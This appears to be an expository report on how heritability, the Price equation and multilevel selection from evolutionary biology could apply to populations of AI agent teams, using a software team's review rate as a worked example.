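# Heritability of team-level traits in populations of AI agent teams

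## What would it mean for an AI agent team to pass on its traits?

An AI agent team is several AI agents that work together on tasks. Each agent, or member, is a language model with written instructions and access to tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Heritability, a term from plant and animal genetics, is the share of the differences between parents that reappears in their offspring. When people build new agent teams from old ones, heritability is how much of a team's difference from its contemporaries reappears in its successors.

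No published study appears to have measured the heritability of traits in whole agent teams. The concepts come from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long argued over whether groups of organisms can evolve as groups. Applying them to software is an inference, and they fit better in some respects than in others.

### A software team and its review rate

An AI agent team that writes software for a company might have three members. A planner breaks each request, such as one for a new login page, into smaller jobs. A coder writes the code for each job, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. All three may run on the same trained language model, called the base model, and differ only in their instructions and tools.

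The team's configuration is the written record of its roles, prompts (the instructions to each member), tools, coordination rules and choice of model. One coordination rule might be that the coder hands over any change longer than fifty lines. An engineer can use this record to start the team again next month or to start twenty copies in twenty departments, and each start is a new deployment.

The team's review rate is the share of its outputs that the reviewer checks before release. If the team releases 200 changes in a month and the reviewer checked 140 of them, the review rate is 70 percent. This is a team-level trait because it describes the whole team. Selection could easily push it too low, since review takes time and a company that judges its teams by speed may end up copying the ones that skip it.

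### Three conditions for evolution

The standard account of what selection needs comes from the geneticist Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (fitness differences), and parents and offspring are correlated in what they contribute to later generations (heritability). While all three hold, the population will change.

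Lewontin's principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance. He wrote that a population would evolve whether the correlation between parents and offspring arose from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture. The principles also do not require a struggle over scarce resources: two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also pointed out that the argument still holds if one replaces the word "individual" with "population", "species" or "community", and it does not rule out a population of agent teams.

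His third principle needs a correction, however. Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the trait must be heritable, but fitness need not be. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height then makes no difference to anyone's number of offspring. For the software teams, then, the review rate has to carry over, whether or not successful teams have successful successors.

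Two other features of agent teams are compatible with evolution on Godfrey-Smith's account. Engineers choose which teams to copy, much as breeders choose cattle, but he regards the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for evolutionary theory. Engineers also change configurations on purpose, whereas textbook mutations are random. He argues that evolution can still occur when variation has a direction, although selection may then explain less of the result. If every engineer who copies a team also rewrites its prompts to require more review, review rates will rise mostly because of the rewriting.

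A made-up case shows why the third condition matters. A company runs four teams with review rates of 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent, an average of 60. It shuts down the two lowest, which raises the average to 80. It then builds two new teams from the record of each remaining team and retires the old ones. If every new team reviews as much as its parent did, the average stays at 80, and the next round of selection can start from there. But if the review rates depended on which jobs happened to arrive, and the new teams' rates bear no relation to their parents', the new rates will scatter around 60 again, and repeating the process will produce no lasting increase.

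Selection took place in both versions of the story. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) likewise distinguish selection among groups of organisms, which does not strictly need heritability, from sustained change through that selection, which does.

On Godfrey-Smith's account, evolution requires parents and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Agent teams may not meet this requirement, because many of them run on the same base model and may behave much alike for that reason alone. If every team in the company reviews 70 percent of its work, and every new team does too, copying fidelity is excellent, since each offspring closely matches its parent. But the parents' review rates don't differ, so offspring have no differences to inherit and selection can't act on the trait. Godfrey-Smith also cites a formulation by the biologist John Endler in which the link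 between parent and offspring must be at least partly independent of a common environment. A parent and an offspring team in the same strict department might both review a great deal because the department insists on it, and they would stop resembling each other once one of them moved.

### Two ways to count a group's success

An organism's fitness is roughly the number of its offspring. A group's fitness can be either the number of offspring its members produce, wherever those offspring end up, or the number of new groups it produces. Bourrat (2019) credits this distinction to the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler, who set it out in 1988. Selection on the first count is called multilevel selection 1, or first-kind selection, and selection on the second is called multilevel selection 2, or second-kind selection.

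The theoretical biologist Gardner (2015) notes in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that counting new groups and counting new members can rank the same groups differently when group size varies. For example, if two software teams have three members each, one might produce four new teams of three, for twelve new members, while the other produces two new teams of nine, for eighteen. The first team does better by number of new teams but worse by number of new members.

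They also track different kinds of change. First-kind selection changes how common each type of member is. For example, a prompt might make a coder ask for review more often. If teams with this coder do well, engineers might copy the coder into all kinds of teams. The prompt would then spread because it helps the teams that use it, but no team would need a recognisable successor. This could happen even if teams dissolved and re-formed at random after every project.

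The second kind of selection changes how common each type of team is, so it requires successors. For "planner, coder and reviewer with a 90 percent review rate" to become more common, such teams must leave more new teams than others do, and those new teams must also have high review rates. If the new teams had review rates unrelated to their parents', the successful type would be lost each time it reproduced. Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018), in *Trait heritability in major transitions*, make the general point about the evolution of single cells into multicellular bodies. When selection acts on a trait of the collective, the heritability of that trait determines how large the response is. If the heritability is zero, even strong selection produces no response.

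Bourrat finds the distinction problematic in several respects, and Gardner wants to abolish it. Gardner shows that one can break a group's traits, including its reproductive success, into contributions from each member, even when those traits seem to belong to the group alone. If he is right, counting groups adds nothing fundamental to a careful account of their members.

For agent teams there is still a practical reason to count teams. An engineer who redeploys a team usually copies its whole record, including every role, so the planner, coder and reviewer reproduce together or not at all. Gardner himself notes that the members of a social insect colony belong to different classes, such as queens and workers. He finds that in many such cases no meaningful relation between trait and fitness exists at the level of the whole group. A planner and a reviewer are at least as unlike each other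 as a queen and a worker, so averaging their separate reproductive successes would make little sense, and counting offspring teams avoids doing so.

### Which team is the parent?

Second-kind selection requires knowing which group is the parent of which. Parentage is easy to establish for cattle but hard for groups. Biologists who breed groups in the laboratory know it because they arrange it themselves. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, describes one of his experiments on a small cress, in which each population had sixteen plants. From nine populations he kept the three with the largest average leaf area and let each found three new populations.

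Goodnight contrasts two schemes used in models of group selection. In a propagule pool, each selected group founds its own offspring groups without mixing with the others, so differences between lines of groups can build up over generations. In a migrant pool, new groups draw their members at random from a mixture of all the selected groups, so separate lines do not persist.

Copying a team's full configuration resembles a propagule pool. A company might instead collect its best prompts and tools in a shared library and assemble each new team from there. This resembles a migrant pool, and it makes it hard to identify any one team as the parent.

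Following the propagule pool, this report uses "parent team" for an earlier deployment and "offspring team" for a new deployment that someone has built from the parent's record, with or without changes. Other definitions could give a team assembled from a library several parents, or trace descent through individual members.

The definition distinguishes a team that leaves offspring from one that only persists. Suppose the software team runs for a year and its review rate climbs from 50 to 80 percent because its members keep notes on past failures and consult them. The change has lasted, but there is still only one team, so heritability as defined here does not apply. The closest biological comparison is an animal that learns. The team has an offspring, whose review rate can be compared with its own, only when an engineer uses its recorded configuration to start a new deployment. Whether the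 notes are passed on too is a separate and important question, because the configuration as defined above does not include them.

Differences in persistence can still change the make-up of a population. Godfrey-Smith calls it culling when individuals of one type die at a higher rate than those of another and none reproduce. He concludes that culling is part of evolution by natural selection but does not amount to it alone. The company that shut down its two least careful teams was culling, and its average review rate rose by twenty points without any inheritance. When a firm reports that its agents have "evolved" toward better behaviour, it may only have shut some of them down.

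Any count of offspring teams also has to cover a stated period, because teams with the same number of offspring can produce them at different speeds. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but one type splits more often and takes over the population. If each team of one kind is replaced by two new ones every week, one such team becomes sixteen in four weeks, while a team of a kind that doubles every four weeks becomes two.

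### Traits that add up and traits that do not

Team-level traits can be aggregate or emergent. An aggregate trait is a sum or an average over the members, such as the total computing bill of the software team's planner, coder and reviewer, or the average leaf area of sixteen cress plants. An emergent trait depends on how the members interact. Gardner reports that theorists of group selection typically treat group traits as aggregates, while some researchers hold that they are often emergent and may not even be defined for an individual.

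In the three-member team the review rate is emergent, since no member has a review rate of its own. It depends on whether the planner leaves time for review, whether the coder hands the work over, and whether the reviewer responds before the deadline. If a new coder writes in longer pieces, the review rate will go up under the fifty-line rule, even though the reviewer and the rule are the same.

A different design could make the same trait an aggregate. If five coders work separately, each deciding which of its own changes to submit, and a reviewer always responds, then the team's review rate is the average of the coders' submission rates, weighted by how much each one produces. Whether a trait is an aggregate therefore depends on the team, and predicting how the trait will pass on requires looking at how that team produces it.

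Herron and colleagues insist that a collective's traits, including emergent ones, must be some function of its members' traits, however complicated, and that communication, feedback and surroundings all play a part. Second-kind selection can act on either aggregate or emergent traits. A company that stops copying expensive teams selects on an aggregate trait, and one that stops copying careless teams may be selecting on an emergent one. The two kinds of trait may well differ in how reliably they reappear. Goodnight expects traits that depend on interactions and population structure to be less stable than ordinary individual traits, but he adds that interactions can also greatly raise group-level heritability if the population's structure suits them. For an agent team, the corresponding condition would be that the same members interact again under the same rules in the new deployment.

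### A quantity without an agreed definition

Biologists worked on group selection for decades before they paid much attention to group heritability. In a 2006 book quoted by Herron and colleagues, the philosopher Samir Okasha asked whether the heritability of a collective's character depends on that of its members' characters, and remarked that the literature "has rarely tackled these questions explicitly". Goodnight wrote in 2005 that researchers lacked a good understanding of what contributes to group heritability, or of "how to measure it, or even how to define it". According to Herron and colleagues, animal breeders who studied the inheritance of survival in groups of chickens also found it unclear how to define or estimate group heritability.

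Herron and colleagues list earlier attempts under several names, including group heritability, populational heritability and community heritability. A 1981 study by Montgomery Slatkin measured heritability as the fraction of variation that lies between lines of groups, and found that fraction substantial in laboratory beetles. But many of the studies were about traits of individuals that happen to live in groups, and so about first-kind selection. Heritability in organisms is usually estimated as the slope of offspring trait on parent trait, a method that works for groups only once someone has defined what a group is and which group descends from which.

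Goodnight thought the problem was worst where groups have no clear boundaries. He describes a field study of a wild Impatiens that grew in one continuous stand, so the researchers had to work out from the data that neighbours more than a quarter of a metre away had little effect on a plant's fitness. Agent teams are mostly easier, because a configuration lists the members and a company that keeps deployment logs can look up which record each team came from. Field biologists usually can't trace groups that way. The boundaries are less clear when teams share parts. If six software teams all send their code to one reviewer, each team's review rate depends partly on how much work the other five send, and copying one team's record without that queue may not reproduce its review rate.

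## How is the heritability of a team trait calculated?

Once deployment logs show which team descends from which, the calculation is the one that breeders use for cattle and maize. Plot each parent team's trait on the horizontal axis and the average trait of its offspring teams on the vertical axis, then fit a straight line through the points. The slope of that line is the heritability:

heritability = Cov(offspring, parent) / Var(parent)

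Var, the variance, measures how widely the parents' values spread around their average. Cov, the covariance, measures how much the parents' and offspring's values vary together. A slope of 1 means that a parent ten points above the parents' average has offspring ten points above the offspring's average. A slope of 0 means that a parent's trait doesn't help predict its offspring's. If a new team has several parents, the horizontal axis shows their average.

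### Four teams worked by hand

Suppose a company runs four software teams that review 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of their work. An engineer starts one new team from each team's record, and the new teams review 35, 45, 55 and 65 percent of their work. Both generations average 50 percent.

| Parent | Offspring | Parent minus average | Offspring minus average | Product | Parent's difference squared |
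|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | −30 | −15 | 450 | 900 |
| 40 | 45 | −10 | −5 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 55 | +10 | +5 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 65 | +30 | +15 | 450 | 900 |
| **Average** | | | | **250** | **500** |

The covariance is 250 and the variance is 500, so the slope is 0.5, meaning that half of each parent's difference from its contemporaries reappears in its offspring. Real data would scatter around the line, and four teams would be far too few for a reliable estimate.

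Breeders use the slope to predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. The symbol h² stands for heritability itself, so the value is not squared. The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole parent generation. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

If the company breeds only from its top two teams, the chosen parents average 70, so S is 20 points and R is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. Their offspring score 55 and 65 in the table, which average to the predicted 60, so half of the parents' advantage is lost. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, explains that exceptional parents usually have less exceptional offspring because a parent's measured trait imperfectly predicts what it passes on.

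The prediction also has to account for parents that leave unequal numbers of offspring. If the company builds three new teams from the 60 percent record and one from the 80 percent record, the parents average 65 percent when each is counted once per offspring. S falls to 15 and R to 7.5. In the chapter's example, five chosen parents average 7 units above their population, but the best leaves one offspring and the two weakest leave five each. Counting by offspring reduces S to 4.7, so a breeder who ignored the unequal numbers would overestimate the response by half.

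The equation can also be solved for heritability by dividing the response by the selection differential, which here gives 10/20 = 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry calls this ratio realized heritability.

### When the average moves without selection

If every offspring scores 15 points higher, the new teams review 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. An updated base model might cause this by handing over work for review more readily. The offspring average 65, and each is as far from that average as before, so the covariance is still 250 and the slope is still 0.5. But the company's average rises by 15 points even though every team left one offspring. This is transmission bias, a systematic difference between offspring and parents that arises without selection.

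If the company also breeds only from the top two, the new teams average 75, a rise of 25 points. An analyst who divided that rise by S would get a realized heritability of 1.25 and might credit selection with the whole rise. Selection accounts for only 10 points, the difference between the average for offspring of the chosen teams (75) and the average for offspring of all four (65). The breeder's equation assumes that the average would not change without selection, and a model update violates that assumption.

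The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, keeps the two sources of change apart. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, discuss several versions, one of which suits this case:

change in average = Cov(relative fitness, offspring trait) + average parent-offspring change

A team's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the average number per team. If the top two of four teams each leave two new teams and the others leave none, the relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The covariance between relative fitness and offspring trait is the average of their product minus the average offspring trait across all four records.

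Without the 15-point shift, the products of offspring number and offspring trait are 0, 0, 110 and 130, which average 60. Subtracting the average offspring trait, 50, leaves a covariance of 10. The parent-offspring changes are +15, +5, −5 and −15, which average 0, so the total change is 10 points. With the shift, the products average 75 and the offspring trait averages 65, so the covariance is still 10. The parent-offspring changes average 15, so the total change is 25 points. If all four teams had left one offspring each, the covariance would have been 0 and the total change with the shift would have been 15 points.

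This arithmetic isn't limited to living things. *The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* attributes the Price equation's power to the fact that it doesn't specify what kind of entity evolves or how inheritance works. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it as an exact identity that holds for any two sets of items linked by descent, including groups. He reports that critics call it a tautology, and he accepts that it is a formal equivalence but defends it for the relations it reveals. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, adds that it can't predict anything without further assumptions. An engineer can therefore use the Price equation to account for a generation of teams that already exists, but needs the breeder's equation and its extra assumptions to forecast the next one.

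### What the retired teams would have passed on

Price's original version pairs fitness with the parents' trait and weights the parent-offspring change by fitness. It gives 20 points from selection and −10 from transmission for the four teams without the shift, where the version above gave 10 and 0. Both add up to a 10-point rise.

Okasha and Otsuka try to settle such conflicts by asking what would have happened if one cause had been absent. The average actually rose by 10. If every new team had matched its parent exactly, breeding from the top two would have raised the average by 20, so imperfect transmission made a difference of −10. If all four teams had left equal numbers of offspring, the average would have stayed at 50, so selection made a difference of +10. These differences sum to 0 rather than 10 because the two causes interact, as the teams that bred were also the ones whose offspring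 fell furthest below them. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that the contributions add up only when fitness is unrelated to parent-offspring change. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) argues that their use of counterfactuals is ill-warranted and that partial derivatives give a better causal account.

A more practical difficulty is that the version with offspring traits needs a value for teams that left no offspring. The calculation above used the engineer's trial deployments, which had shown what the two retired records produce. Without those trials, someone has to pick a convention, and the choice changes the answer:

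| Offspring value given to the two retired teams | Selection | Average parent-offspring change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What their records produce in a trial (35 and 45) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The same as the parent (20 and 40) | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| The parent's value plus the average change among teams that bred (10 and 30) | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| The average of the actual new teams (60 and 60) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

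Price assumed no change for parents without offspring. The last row follows the convention in Bourrat (2015), *How to Read 'Heritability' in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, which attributes none of the change in this example to selection. Okasha and Otsuka think causal analysis needs the value those parents' offspring would have had, which nobody can observe directly in organisms. An engineer can often observe it for agent teams, because a team's record outlasts the team. Restarting each retired team from its record would replace the convention with a measurement.

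### When the line bends

The breeder's equation also assumes that offspring values depend linearly on parent values. Suppose records from teams at 40 and 60 percent both produce new teams at 45, while records from teams at 80 percent produce new teams at 75. This could happen if the lower rates mostly reflect which jobs arrived, while only a firm rule in the record can hold a team at 80. Two chosen parents at 60 would then have offspring averaging 45. One parent at 40 and one at 80 also average 60, but their offspring would average 60. The selection differential is the same in both cases, but the offspring averages differ by 15 points.

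Pick, Lemon and colleagues, in *Decomposing phenotypic skew and its effects on the predicted response*, found a bend of this kind in the body size of wild blue tits. Many of the smallest chicks were small because of their surroundings, so their size predicts little about the size of any offspring they might have. The line is steeper among larger birds. Small chicks also tended to die before breeding, so a direct comparison of parents with offspring covers mostly the steep part. Pick and colleagues estimated that this overstates heritability by about 22 percent for leg length and about 65 percent for body mass. A company would risk the same kind of overestimate if it compared offspring only with the successful teams it had chosen to copy.

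Heywood (2005), in *An exact form of the breeder's equation*, used the Price equation to split the total change into five components. One is the h²S of the simple breeder's equation, where h² is the slope of offspring on parents. The simple equation leaves out the other four, which are three kinds of transmission bias and a "spurious response" that can appear when the parent-offspring relation and the trait-fitness relation are both curved.

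### Perfect copying and no heritability

An engineer might object that calculating heritability is unnecessary for software, because computers copy a team's configuration files exactly and so every trait of the team must be completely heritable.

But even with perfect copying, selection cannot change a trait when the parents do not differ in it, as with the teams that all reviewed 70 percent of their work. If every parent reviews 50 percent and every offspring matches it, the covariance and the variance are both 0, so the slope is 0/0, which is undefined. S is 0 whichever two teams the company chooses, and the Price equation also gives a change of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly restricts the word "heritable" to traits that vary in the population.

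Heritability can also be complete when fidelity is poor. If parents with trait values of 20, 40, 60 and 80 have offspring with values of 35, 55, 75 and 95, no offspring matches its parent, but the slope is exactly 1. The differences between parents are passed on in full, so selection would have its full effect.

Real teams would not all measure exactly 50 percent, because the jobs vary from month to month. Suppose four records would give 49, 50, 50 and 51 percent under identical conditions, a variance of 0.5, and the changing mix of jobs adds a variance of 100. Then the records account for only 0.5 of the total variance of 100.5, so the slope is about 0.005, even if the engineer copies every file without error.

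Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, gives a formula that shows the error in the objection. In the simplest case, he writes heritability as the product of two factors: how completely an entity's own properties pass to its offspring, and the share of the trait's variation that those properties cause. Exact file copying sets the first factor to 1, but the second can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the four-team example, the slope was 0.5 with exactly copied files, which would mean that half of the variance in review rates came from the records and half from circumstances not recorded in any file.

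The objection is an easy mistake to make because "heritability" has two meanings. *Rethinking heritability*, by Gamma and Liebrenz, describes two markedly different concepts in use side by side: a technical one, the share of variance in a population, and a more common biological one. A team whose record lists a reviewer has inherited that feature in the everyday sense, but the feature's heritability in the technical sense is undefined if every team has a reviewer.

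When records are copied exactly, selection also uses up the variation it needs. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes this in plants that breeders propagate as clones. The response in a single generation is at least as large as with sexual reproduction, but selection quickly removes the variation among clones, and only mutation restores it. If the company keeps the best two of four records and then the better of those two, every team runs the same record after two rounds. The teams' measured review rates will still differ with their jobs, so S can be above 0, but choosing among identical records brings no response. Selection can produce further change only if someone edits the records, and those edits may introduce transmission bias, as later evidence on prompts rewritten by language models will show.

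### Narrow and broad sense

Geneticists usually define heritability as a share of variance. Broad-sense heritability, H², is the share of a trait's total variance that comes from all genetic differences. Narrow-sense heritability, h², counts only the additive part, meaning the effects that genes have independently of one another. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a gene for height has two versions. Organisms with two short copies are 1 unit high, and those with one or two tall copies are 2 units high. Replacing a short copy with a tall one adds 1 unit if the other copy is short and nothing if it is tall, so the effects do not simply add up. Genes at different places in the genome can also interact.

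The distinction matters because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. A parent passes on half its genes, and combinations that worked well in the parent may break up in the offspring, so breeders of sexual organisms rely mainly on the additive part. An asexual organism passes on its whole genome, with the combinations intact. For asexual reproduction, *Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives a slope equal to H² and a response of R = H²S.

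A team that an engineer copies whole is like an asexual organism, because it passes on its whole combination of parts. Suppose a company's teams have a coder who writes either long or short pieces, and only some teams have a rule that sends changes longer than fifty lines to the reviewer. Teams with both the long-writing coder and the rule review 80 percent of their work, and all others review 40 percent. With one team of each of the four kinds, the average is 50 and the variance is 300. The best additive model adds 20 points for each ingredient, which predicts rates of 30, 50, 50 and 70, with a variance of 200. The other 100 comes from the combination of the coder and the rule. If differences in the jobs teams are given add another 100, the total variance is 400. Broad-sense heritability is then 300/400 = 0.75, and narrow-sense heritability is 200/400 = 0.5.

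If engineers copy the whole record, every new team that gets the long-writing coder also gets the rule, and 0.75 is the right figure. If they assemble new teams from a shared library, a team may get the coder without the rule, and 0.5 is the closer figure. Applying this to teams is an inference from genetics, but an analyst need not settle it in advance. Heywood argues that the narrow-sense ratio approximates the slope of offspring on parents, not the reverse. A slope the company measures under its own copying practice already includes whatever that practice preserves.

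### More than one notion of heritability

The share of variance and the slope can also give different numbers. Bourrat finds both in evolutionary theory and calls them the variance approach and the regression approach. They give the same number when the parents' surroundings are unrelated both to their offspring's surroundings and to the genes.

His counterexample is a population of genetically identical plants, some in rich soil and some in poor soil, whose offspring grow in the same soil as their parents. Plants in rich soil are taller and so are their offspring, so the slope is positive. The variance approach gives a heritability of zero because there are no genetic differences. If taller plants also leave more offspring, the two approaches disagree about whether height is evolving by natural selection. Bourrat finds this unsatisfactory because whether selection produces evolution is a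 matter of fact and should not depend on how heritability is defined.

The same conflict could arise in a company. Suppose four teams run on identical records in four departments whose managers require reviews of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the work. If each new team stays in its parent's department, the slope is 1. If the company copies the top two teams into all four departments, the breeder's equation with a slope of 1 predicts an average review rate of 70 percent. The new teams will average 50 percent because the departments set the rates. To predict this, the company needed the share of variance due to the records, which is zero.

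Bourrat also finds a problem with the variance approach, which refers only to genes and so would give cultural traits no heritability. Read literally, it would give the traits of agent teams none either. The regression approach applies to any parents and offspring but does not separate the causes of their resemblance. Bourrat's own definition replaces genes with intrinsic properties and counts resemblance toward heritability when it originates in the parents' intrinsic properties. A property is intrinsic in his sense if any dependence on outside things is the same for every member of the population. This definition correctly gives the height of the identical plants a heritability of zero.

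Applying the definition to teams would take judgment. Bourrat would count a plant's effect on the soil in which its offspring grow toward heritability, if inherited differences in its leaves cause that effect. By analogy, if a team's prompts lead it to leave thorough tests in a shared code base, those tests may make review easier for its offspring, and the resulting resemblance would count. Bourrat also notes that a biologist may treat gut microbes either as part of an animal or as part of its surroundings. He thinks that there is generally no right answer, but that researchers who choose differently cannot compare their results. An analyst of agent teams must likewise decide whether a shared reviewer or a store of notes is part of the team, and should report that choice with the heritability estimate.

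The slope can also be negative or greater than 1, unlike a share of variance, as Bourrat noted in 2015. If engineers overcorrect by cutting review in the teams that do the most and adding it in the others, parents at 20, 40, 60 and 80 might have offspring at 65, 55, 45 and 35. The slope would then be −0.5, and copying only the two most careful teams would lower the average from 50 to 40.

In the same work he argued that the slope should include parents that survive into the next generation, since surviving has the same effect on a population's make-up as reproducing. Suppose the company keeps its teams at 60 and 80 running and adds one new team from each, at 55 and 65. The four teams average 65, a rise of 15 points. Counting each survivor as its own offspring gives a slope of 0.75, which accounts for the full rise (0.75 × 20 = 15). If only new deployments count as offspring, the heritability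 is still 0.5, and the extra 5 points come from the old teams that kept running.

### One population in one range of environments

*Heritability in the genomics era* (Visscher, Hill and Wray, 2008) defines heritability as a population parameter. A heritability of 0.5 describes the differences among the teams in one company at one time. It does not mean that 40 of a team's 80 points come from its record. The encyclopedia entry credits Lewontin with pointing out that people who use heritability figures often mistakenly apply them to individuals.

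Heritability changes when the population or its surroundings change, even if the engineers copy files as accurately as before. In the four-team example, the total variance was 500, with 250 from the records and 250 from circumstances. If the company evened out the flow of jobs so that circumstances contributed only 50, heritability would be 250/300, or 0.83, with the same records. If it kept the uneven jobs but its records became more alike, contributing only 50, heritability would be 50/300, or 0.17.

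Poor measurement lowers the heritability estimate because errors add to the total variance. *Misconceptions about the heritability*, animal-breeding course material from Groen Kennisnet, gives the example of farmers keeping poor records of worm infections in sheep. Better records improve the estimate, though it may still be low if the sheep differ little genetically. Incomplete logs of which changes a reviewer checked would also lower the estimated heritability of review rates.

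A single heritability figure is least informative when configurations respond differently to the same change in environment. Suppose two configurations both review 80 percent of their work in a quiet month, but in a busy month one still reviews 70 percent while the other reviews only 20 percent. The records then have no effect on the review rate in the quiet month but a large effect in the busy one. In a 1974 paper, Lewontin proposed plotting each genotype's trait across a range of environments, a graph called a norm of reaction. For agent teams, this would mean running each configuration at several workloads, which is much easier than raising identical animals in several climates.

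Bourrat agrees that applying a heritability value from one population to another is generally unwarranted, but adds that the value is still useful in the population where it was measured, as the success of breeding programmes shows. A company can therefore use the heritability it estimates from last quarter's teams to help choose which teams to copy next quarter, provided that the jobs, the base models and the mix of configurations stay much the same.

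## Does a team trait inherit better or worse than the traits of its members?

A company that wants more of its code reviewed could copy the teams with the highest review rates, or it could copy the individual coders that submit the most work and place them in new teams. Which method brings the larger change depends partly on whether the trait is more heritable in teams or in members. Biologists often expected traits to be less heritable in groups. Herron and colleagues quote Simpson, a theorist who held that some standard theory made the rise of new kinds of individual, such as multicellular bodies, "impossible", partly because he took the traits of cells to be far more heritable than those of the groups they form. Two later models give different answers because they make different assumptions about who a group's members are and whether they stay together.

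### Averaging out the members' luck

Herron and colleagues modelled groups of genetically identical members that reproduce asexually, such as colonies of algae. In their model, every group has the same number of members, and the group's trait is a linear function of its members' traits, such as their sum or average. The closest agent team would have several coders with identical instructions and equal output, so that the team's review rate is the average of their submission rates.

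Suppose coders' rates vary for three reasons. Their instructions differ between teams and pass to offspring teams, which contributes a variance of 1. Their surroundings, such as a busy or quiet department, affect all the coders in a team alike but change with each deployment, which contributes another 1. Each coder's own luck with the jobs it receives contributes 2. A single coder's rate then has a variance of 4, of which 1 is inherited, so its heritability is 0.25.

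Averaging over a team of four partly cancels the coders' luck. The average of four independent values has a quarter of the variance of one, so luck now contributes 2/4 = 0.5. Instructions and surroundings are the same for all four coders, so averaging doesn't reduce their variance and they still contribute 1 each. The team's total variance is 2.5, and its heritability is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

Herron and colleagues proved that, in general, the ratio of group heritability to member heritability is approximately the total variance among members divided by the variance among group averages. Here the ratio is 4/2.5 = 1.6, so a member heritability of 0.25 gives a group heritability of 0.4. Group averages cannot vary more than members do, so the ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the members of each group are identical.

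Larger teams average out more of their members' individual luck. Heritability is 0.47 with sixteen coders, but it can never exceed 0.5, because adding coders doesn't average out the effect of the department they share.

Heritability is 60 percent higher for teams than for coders, but if the company keeps the same fraction of each, the response to selection is only 26 percent higher, because team averages vary less than individual coders. The standard deviation is 1.58 for teams and 2 for coders. The response is proportional to heritability times standard deviation, which is 0.63 for teams and 0.5 for coders.

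### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

The team's advantage in heritability shrinks when surroundings vary more. If departments contributed a variance of 10 instead of 1, a coder's heritability would be 1/13, or 0.077, and a team's would be 1/11.5, or 0.087. Herron and colleagues also simulated 32-cell groups with traits that are not simple sums. The group's diameter was always more heritable than the size of its cells. Its swimming speed, and its chance of surviving a predator that eats only small groups, were more heritable under most conditions but could be less heritable when surroundings differed strongly between groups.

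Variation in group size lowers the heritability of a group's trait more, because it affects that trait without affecting the members' traits. When the number of cells varied with a standard deviation of a quarter of its average, the heritability of total group size was only about 55 percent of the heritability of cell size. Some agent teams would have the same problem. If a configuration fixes the number of coders at four and each costs $10 a day, the daily bill is $40. If it instead lets the planner start as many coders as a job seems to need, the same configuration may produce bills of $30 or $50. The average cost per coder would be a steadier trait than the total.

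Agent teams may also break the assumption that members' luck is independent, because coders that run on the same base model may misread the same kind of request in the same way. If half of the variance due to luck were common to all four coders, the team's heritability would be 1/3.25, or 0.31. If all of it were common, the team's trait would inherit no better than a single coder's. How far language models' errors cancel as a group grows has to be measured, and a later section takes up that question.

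### The test in yeast

Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, using yeast they had engineered to grow in clusters. Deleting one gene leaves new cells attached to their mother cells. Deleting any of three others makes the cells longer, and long cells crowd each other less, so a cluster can grow to more cells before it breaks apart. The cells' length-to-width ratio averaged 1.26 in the unmodified strain and 2.02 in the most elongated one, and the number of cells in a cluster when it broke rose roughly linearly with that ratio.

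Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues measured 50 cells and 50 clusters of each of four strains and used these measurements to simulate populations with different proportions of the strains. In nearly all of these populations, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape, even though the mutations had changed cluster size only by changing cell shape. This is good evidence that averaging works in real organisms from the moment groups form. But the study covers only one pair of traits in four strains, and its heritabilities come from simulated populations, not from clusters tracked over several generations. The researchers apply the result only to groups that grow from a single lineage, not to groups of unlike partners.

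### Groups with several parents

Bourrat (2019), in *Evolutionary transitions in heritability and individuality*, models groups whose members are each of type A or type a and copy themselves exactly. In every generation the groups dissolve and the copies form new groups, so a new group may have several parents.

An index, f, measures how far members stay together. If groups have n members and each parent supplies k of the members in any one of its offspring groups, then

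f = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

In groups of four, f is 0 if a parent supplies one member, 1/3 if it supplies two and 1 if it supplies all four.

A group with several parents only partly resembles each one, so the regression slope of offspring on a single parent understates heritability. Geneticists double that slope for organisms with two parents, and Bourrat likewise multiplies it by the number of parents, n/k.

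When pairs form at random, the share of type A in a pair has a heritability of 1, the same as for the members. An AA pair supplies one A to a new pair and an aa pair supplies one a, while a random member of the population fills the other place. Parent pairs that differ by 100 percentage points therefore have offspring that differ by 50 on average, so the slope is 0.5. The heritability is twice the slope because each new pair has two parents. For additive traits in general, if a parent team supplies k of the n members of a new team, the slope is k/n and the correction is n/k, so their product is 1 however the teams form.

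In Bourrat's groups, the group trait is thus no more heritable than the members' traits, while in those of Herron and colleagues it is. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since averaging has nothing to cancel when members copy themselves perfectly. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Bourrat states (without giving the derivation) that the two heritabilities stay equal even when random noise affects the members' traits. The make-up of the groups also matters, because averaging cancels only noise when members are identical but also cancels inherited differences when they are mixed.

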